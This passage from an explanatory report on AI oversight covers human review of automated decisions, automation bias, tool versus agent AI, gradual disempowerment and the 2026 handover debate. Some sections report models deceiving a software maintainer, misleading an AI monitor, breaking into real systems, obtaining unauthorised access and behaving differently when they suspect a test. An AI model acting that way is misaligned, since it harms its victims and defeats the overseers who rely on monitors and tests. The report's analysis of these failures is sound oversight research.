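Human carelessness and the model's bad behavior can therefore both have been necessary for the incidents, so pointing to one is no reason to dismiss the other. It would be a mistake to conclude from the closed connection that nothing was wrong with Mythos 5, or from the 3% that a company can stop checking its sandboxes.

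Blame is a separate matter, because only people can deserve it. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and failed to make sure that its partner's exercises were closed, so it is responsible for both causes. Hiltzik is right that incidents like these can always be traced to people. They include those who trained the model as well as those who ran the test, and the two groups would have had different things to fix.

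### When a model suspects a test

The low figures for the latest models may partly reflect the models' suspicion that they were being tested, in which case they could behave worse in real use. In the November tests, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that an early version of the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the replays because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

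Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks its conduct is being graded, but it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks it is playing a hacking game. The comparisons between models could therefore be wrong in either direction, by an amount nobody yet knows.

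The real incidents partly avoid this problem because their victims were real, but there were very few incidents. They all happened in hacking exercises where the models were assigned to attack something and the usual filters were off. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. That suggests such behaviour is rare, although Claude itself did much of the searching, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth incident.

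Most of the evidence also comes from organisations describing their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have products to sell, and AISI had to explain why its test had reached members of the public. The evidence has had some outside scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation of the OpenAI models, and Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. Anthropic judged its models more harshly in its second account of its incidents than in its first, which is some reason to trust the second.

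Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it thinks the setting is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while breaking into a real company's database.

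## Does a human reviewer keep the decision human?

After a few wrongful refusals, the benefits office would probably require a caseworker to approve the agent's recommendations. This is the usual remedy for delegation, but it protects claimants only if the caseworker would refuse to sign when the agent is wrong, and a signature alone doesn't show that they would.

### What an approval requires

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels of human supervision, from closest to loosest. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and checks the overall results.

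Many writers call the aim "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, which they call tracking, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it, which they call tracing. An agent that demands hospital letters from people whose family doctors have already confirmed their illness fails tracking, because the office wanted letters only as proof of illness. If the caseworker signs without understanding why the agent refused, the decision probably fails tracing too.

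Besides the agent's summary, the caseworker needs the file itself and enough time to read it. The caseworker must also know the rules well enough to recognise a mistake, and have both the power to refuse and a reason to use it. If every disagreement requires a page of justification and the manager counts closed cases, most people will learn to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

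Human reviewers who are short of time can miss serious defects even when no AI is involved, as happened at a court in Los Angeles. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that the court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and the researchers' trained checkers took 14 minutes per request. In a random sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court had granted all 92. It had the expertise and the power to refuse, so lack of time is the most likely explanation for the errors.

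### Counting the errors that get through

An office can say that a person approved every decision whether its reviewers spend six minutes or thirty seconds on each case, but the shorter review may catch far fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 2,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 90% leave 200 errors, while reviewers who catch 20% leave 1,600. Spending six minutes on each case takes 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. Spending thirty seconds takes about 833 hours, roughly half of one person's year. The catch rate will not depend on time alone.

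Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The system in this example makes 98,000 correct decisions, so reviewers who overturn 1% of them add 980 errors.

| Share of errors caught | Errors left if reviewers overturn no correct decisions | Errors left if they overturn 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 1,180 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 2,580 |

The last figure is worse than having no review at all. If *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of correct decisions they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

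*c* × 2,000 > *f* × 98,000,

so *c* must be more than 49 times *f*. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors can afford to overturn about 1.8% of correct decisions, while those who catch 20% can afford only 0.4%. This counts every error as equally bad. An office that cares most about wrongful refusals could have people review only the refusals, so that any new errors would be wrongful payments.

Real reviewers may overturn far more than 1%. Worledge and colleagues also gave court files to law students, who had up to ten minutes for each. Students working without AI wrongly reported serious defects in 18% of the requests that had none.

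Reviewers may also pay less attention as a system improves. A 2016 review of earlier research found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system's errors fall from 2,000 to 500, but its reviewers start catching only 20% of them instead of 90%. The number of missed errors doubles, from 200 to 400.

### Accepting wrong answers

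Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence is against it. Training does not reliably remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

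The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, though NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than believing bad advice.

A study of mammograms led by Thomas Dratsch has the same limitation, but the effects it measured are much larger. The 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

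In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance to each of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for public benefits. Some worked without AI, while the rest saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set between 53% and 100%. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without AI were right 38% of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points.

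Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two thirds. Only four of the questions in this comparison were easy, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but some caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

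The best military evidence is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education.

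The public's answers came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it, while people who know more tend to judge it better. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, so their training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, received a small amount of course credit, and were better at identifying aircraft before receiving any advice. The statistical analysis adjusted for their greater skill, but it could not show how they would behave after a week of little sleep while a commander waited for their answer.

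### Rejecting right answers

People also ignore good advice. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right even when the chatbot's answers were all correct. The cadets were no better than the public at following correct advice, although that measure counts anyone who kept their first answer, whatever their reason.

Such mistakes can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

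Reviewers may also reintroduce prejudices that a system was built to avoid. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. When they ignored it, they tended to follow their own preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

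Reviewers therefore need a better way to tell the machine's errors from its correct decisions. Simply telling them to trust it less would be a mistake, because they might catch more errors but would probably also overturn more correct decisions, which are far more numerous.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They relied on people to correct algorithms, although most of the research suggested that people could not do so reliably. Green argues that weak oversight can do harm as well as fail, because officials can use the promise of a human check to justify adopting a bad system they might otherwise have had to reject.

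One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised that the program might be inaccurate or biased, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they could still overrule it. Green replies that if people often need to overrule a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

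Some official guidance tries to stop reviewers from approving decisions without checking them by treating a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. This is a poor test because careful and careless reviewers can have similar agreement rates. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who never opens a file agrees 100% of the time. The careless reviewer could also reach 98% by overturning one case in fifty at random.

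Green's survey predates today's language models, and some later studies of assisted review have had better results. But his argument about false reassurance applies whenever an agency relies on reviewers without finding out how many errors they catch, even if review sometimes works.

Green adds that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

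One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes and stalled the plane, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at manual flying.

Operators can deserve some of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had reportedly been watching a video, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had left one person alone to monitor the car, a job that most people do badly after a few hours.

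The caseworker in the benefits office could end up in a similar position. Someone who spends thirty seconds on each file can sign 840 in a seven-hour day. With a 2% error rate, about 17 of those decisions are wrong. If the caseworker catches a fifth of them, about 13 wrong decisions still go out each day under the caseworker's name.

### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Better together*, a paper on the Act's approach to fairness, describes the main purpose of this oversight as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers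 with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so the Act would cover the benefits office if it were in the EU. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

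Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging AI output and still did worse when some of it was wrong. The article also doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes that the law require evidence that oversight works.

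### How to make review work

Human oversight does sometimes succeed, according to the same article. People have taken over from self-driving cars in time to avoid danger, and child welfare workers have corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work.

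*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of a chatbot that helped prepare for patients' appointments with specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were probably not copying it. But the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors agreed with the chatbot or ignored it, or what they would have done with a bad recommendation.

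The Los Angeles court project gives better evidence that AI can improve review. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer and quotes the passages in the file that support it. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They correctly rejected 82% of the requests with the most serious defects, compared with 73% for students without it, but only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect, so this gain could be luck. They wrongly rejected 9% of the other requests, compared with 18%. They sometimes followed the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them. However, the students had more time than the court's staff do.

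The quotations probably helped because checking a quotation is faster than searching 55 pages. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) went further and showed some people checking facts the evidence an AI had found but not its verdict. They did better than unaided checkers when the AI's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The benefits office could do something similar by showing the caseworker the relevant medical records and asking for a decision before revealing the agent's.

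Other designs try to warn people about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed cases with help from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in half of its recommendations. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The light would do little to reveal a mistake that all the models shared. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding doubtful predictions altogether made clinicians miss more cases that needed attention.

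An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. If the benefits office adds 200 wrongly decided files to the queue and the caseworkers catch 40, the office learns that they catch about 20% of errors of that kind. Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that any human review works, and obtain public approval. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, similarly suggests that American courts should defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems properly. One audit can improve many decisions. If it finds a fault that causes half of the 2,000 errors, fixing the fault prevents 1,000 of them without anyone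 reading 100,000 files. Caputo adds that a significant change to the model should trigger a new legal process, which matters because an audit of last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's.

### When the reviewer is the safeguard

The tool view's main advice is to keep authority with people, so it depends on human control being real. If a caseworker has thirty seconds and no practical way to refuse, the agent has the authority regardless of the rules. After the strike on Minab, an assurance that a human makes the final decision would have meant more if it had included what that human knew and how long they had. An office that takes the tool view seriously has to pay for the 10,000 hours, find a cheaper method that it has tested, or not use AI for that decision. Competition may make it hard to keep paying for the hours.

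People who worry about unintended goals expect more of the reviewer, who has to notice misconduct that looks like ordinary work. A request for a hospital letter seems reasonable in any single file. The problem shows only when someone compares districts and finds that rural claimants almost never succeed. A careful, honest reviewer in the loop could miss this for years, so the office also needs someone over the loop to look for patterns across cases.

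A good average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 errors come from a learned tendency that produces plausible refusals, and the other 1,900 are ordinary slips. Reviewers who catch 90% of the slips and 5% of the plausible refusals catch 86% of all the errors. But they leave 190 slips and 95 plausible refusals, so the tendency's share of the errors rises from a twentieth to a third. If the developers then use the reviewers' approvals as a reward in further training, they will reinforce the refusals that reviewers miss.

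An AI agent may also do harm before a reviewer has anything to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual forms of oversight are designed for a system that produces an output and a person who receives it. An agent with access to the payment records could alter them before making a recommendation that looks sound.

Human review has nevertheless stopped a deceptive system at least once. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in the UK test could read the malicious code directly and had the power to refuse it. Anthropic's AI monitor did worse because the model's written reasoning misled it. The benefits agent's explanation could mislead a caseworker in the same way if the caseworker reads it before the claimant's file.

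## Can AI be kept a tool, and should it be?

If it is so hard to check what an AI agent does, people could instead build AI that gives advice and never acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a small research group worried about machines with unintended goals.

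### Advice without action

Karnofsky's proposal changes one step in a program. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out, whereas a tool shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, his example, plans routes better than most people can, but the user still does the driving. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

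Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. A driver can check a route at a glance and has little doubt about what makes a good one. But a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

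Yudkowsky's reply is strong for plans that nobody can check, but weaker for a benefit claim, where a caseworker can compare the advice with the file. Even when a plan is hard to follow, advice gives people time to get a second opinion, which they lose if an agent has already acted.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete advisers even if advisers are safer. One reason is that people are slow. An agent that takes one second over each of 1,000 steps finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals add more than eight hours.

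Branwen's less obvious reason is that agents can learn faster, because they can choose what to try next. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,000 furnace settings that melts a new alloy. An AI that picks its own experiments can try the middle setting, rule out half the range and repeat, so it needs about ten experiments. An AI that is only given results from randomly chosen settings would usually need more than a thousand.

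Branwen has largely been right about what companies would build. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code in September. The first of three goals in OpenAI's June plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), is an automated AI researcher. OpenAI expects AI systems to be doing a significant share of its research alongside its staff by March 2028, although the plan also says that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

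This doesn't show that agents must take over everywhere. The benefits office has no competitor that will put it out of business for being slow, and where there is competition, a law could require every competitor to keep a person in charge. The same model can advise in one office and act in another, depending on the software around it. So Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents now mostly describes how much authority an organisation chooses to give a model, and thousands of organisations make that choice separately. The exception is a model that obtains access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

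*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revived the idea of a system that doesn't act. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. It could also estimate whether an agent's next action was likely to do harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. This partly answers Branwen, because the Scientist AI would work at machine speed. Its estimates would still have to be accurate, and developers would have to show that its own training had not given it unwanted tendencies.

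### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its operator asked. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. Besides voting and suing, people can strike, emigrate or stop cooperating, as Harald Jäger did at the Berlin Wall.

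AI then becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another. The benefits office replaces its caseworkers because claimants get faster answers, and a bank replaces its loan officers because fewer borrowers default. Each change may be an improvement. An organisation that refuses may lose money, customers or elections to one that doesn't, so the process can continue even if most of the people involved dislike where it is going.

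As institutions need people less, people have less leverage over them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing ordinary people's wages and spending. A long general strike would nearly bankrupt it. If it later gets 80% from a few companies that run AI systems, a strike by everyone else would do much less damage, and ministers would probably listen to the companies first. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since their rulers can pay for an army without asking much of their citizens.

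Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies with few employees and large profits can lobby for laws that suit them. Voters may depend on AI to explain those laws, and on media written mostly by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within 20 years. Elections could then continue but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI had rebelled.

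Sensible steps can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 1,000 organisations can each gain 10 by replacing their staff with AI, and each replacement does 15 worth of damage to people's influence, spread evenly over all 1,000. An organisation that goes ahead gains 10 and loses only 0.015 from its own decision. Once all of them have gone ahead, each has gained 10 and lost 15.

### Would people really lose control?

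Pensioners are a problem for this argument. They have stopped working and armies don't want them, yet they do well in many democracies because they vote. Perhaps everyone could live like a pensioner, but today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and governments still need those workers. We don't know how long votes would protect people if governments needed nobody's work.

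Another objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If systems do what their users ask, a citizen could ask one to read every proposed law and object to the bad ones. This might help a great deal, especially if it made organising easier. But companies would have AI too, probably more of it, and a personal assistant can't by itself stop an employer from cutting jobs to keep up with a rival.

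So far, people have kept more of their place in the economy than some expected. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people who expected machines to take over would have predicted much higher unemployment if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago. That is a fair point against confident timetables, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process, which is compatible with full employment today.

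In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy" in which machines run institutions by themselves. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and languages, and to markets and bureaucracies, which systematically reorganise relationships among people. In their view, someone who consults a language model is dealing with the many people who wrote its training text, though it feels like dealing with a machine.

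The benefits agent would then be a new arrangement among officials, claimants and the people who wrote thousands of old files. It might change who has power in the office, but it would not remove people from the office. Farrell and Shalizi expect the future to come from imperfect technology colliding with imperfect institutions, and think stories about all-knowing machine bureaucracies are too simple to be much use.

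Farrell and Shalizi are probably right that institutions will stay messier than the stories suggest. Their comparison is harder to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents rebuilt their message board without any person taking part, which a library doesn't do. People can also lose most of their influence without disappearing from a bureaucracy. If an office goes from 400 caseworkers to four, the four who remain can't do much by going on strike, and they can't read 100,000 files. So even if Farrell and Shalizi are right, the main worry of Kulveit and colleagues remains.

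### When refusing has victims

People who want to keep decisions in human hands sometimes overlook the harm this can do. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars would halve that number, a country that insisted on human drivers would be choosing to let 20,000 more people die each year, including some who were never asked whether they valued human control that much.

The same argument applies to some decisions that seem to call for human judgement. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied how New York judges decide which defendants must wait for trial in jail. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The estimates come from past records, so the gain in a real court might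 be smaller. But if it were even half as large, heeding Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges would keep many people in jail who could safely be released.

Some people extend this reasoning to the whole of society, an idea they call "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) explains it as humanity surviving but entrusting its direction to AI. On Teslo's reading, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose that direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If such an AI were wiser and kinder than any government, refusing its help could cause far more deaths than refusing automated cars.

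A transport authority can compare road deaths involving automated cars and human drivers on the same streets, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a machine that governs the world. An average taken over a few years also reveals little about rare disasters. If a system saves 1,000 lives a year but has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing two million people, it kills an average of 2,000 people a year, twice as many as it saves. Yet there is a 99% chance that its first ten years will pass without a disaster and look excellent.

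### Legitimacy and the way back

The best argument against handing authority to AI holds even if the AI would decide well. People under colonial rule wanted independence even where the foreign governor was competent, because it was their country. Citizens can accept a law they dislike if they had a say in it and can try to change it. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

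The New York study shows why better predictions don't remove the need for self-government. The algorithm could be used to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of each. Data can't settle how many burglaries a city should accept to keep an innocent person out of jail for a month. Someone has to choose, and the people who will be burgled or jailed have a better claim to choose than the software or its developer. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI itself, proposing that a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments decide how fast AI should advance.

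Power is also much easier to give away than to recover. After ten years without caseworkers, nobody at the benefits office would remember how to decide a claim. Other agencies would have built systems around the office's decisions, and its budget would no longer cover caseworkers' salaries. If the agent then turned out to be unfair, the minister might find it easier to defend the agent than to replace it.

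A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a handover has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year, and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 100 a year. If nobody can undo it, the average result over 20 years is

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −20.

If people can undo it after one bad year, the average result is

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 = +170.

An AI system is equally likely to be faulty whether or not people can take back the power they give it, but it is worth trying only if they can. Automated cars meet this standard fairly well, because a regulator can suspend a company's licence and most adults can still drive, whereas handing over a government meets it badly.

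### The quarrel of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from the Harvard lecture, with a note that the views were Ball's own. In the lecture, Ball had said that people in the industry share an intuition that machines will inevitably come to run companies and governments, though they don't agree that this would be good. Ball rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" but admitted that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

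A week later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. It cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent systems, that this can be done safely, and that it is often the right choice. This claim concerns some of the staff, not company policy. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

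Axios also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had suggested that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first, and had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people. But he had said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

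The rivals did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei responded on the day the article appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared handing authority to AI with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop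 some of that automation, for example where it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop more powerful AI with too little supervision.

Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The remarks Axios quoted don't establish that Amodei supports handover. Nearly all of them concern particular fields, and someone can want AI to fly planes without wanting it to choose the government. The suggestion about distributing resources comes closest to governing, but Amodei offered it as one possibility.

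The distinction between governing and completing tasks is sound at the extremes but unclear between them. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but an AI that decides every claim in the country, with nobody able to check them all, is doing a good part of governing. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control solely because organisations automate tasks that they have good reason to automate. A leader could therefore sincerely oppose AI government and still help bring about something like it.

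### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different boundary in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argued even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposal therefore concerns self-government as well as unintended goals.

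They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on the penalty that developers use to train a language model. It is the number *e* raised to the power of the average penalty over a long text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. Companies could compare scores if they used the same text and counted words in the same way. But perplexity measures ability, not disposition, so Anthropic's ordinary Opus 4.8 and the version it deliberately corrupted might have nearly the same score, though only one attacked the simulated company.

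Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a requirement to prove safeguards would be a real limit if someone enforced it, though nobody does for now.

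### Who gains from saying what

All three companies sell AI, and each stood to gain from its position. Anthropic had gone public the week before the quarrel, and its shares fell below their offer price on the day of Amodei's denial. The company needs to convince investors that it will automate a great deal of work without making the public fear the consequences. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf also thinks Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than its rivals.

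OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic for customers, so they benefit if people associate Anthropic with surrendering to machines. Axios reported that some AI leaders also feared that talk of handing control to AI was adding to a public backlash against the industry. Shared limits would bind Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which says that pausing its own training in September had "a real competitive cost."

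Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without making different products. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher gives this charge some support, but so does the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes when the same charge is made against Amodei. The companies' interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what a company does against its own interests, such as delaying a model, than to what it says about human agency.

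### Four policies

People who see AI as a tool and people who fear unintended goals can support many of the same policies, though often for different reasons.

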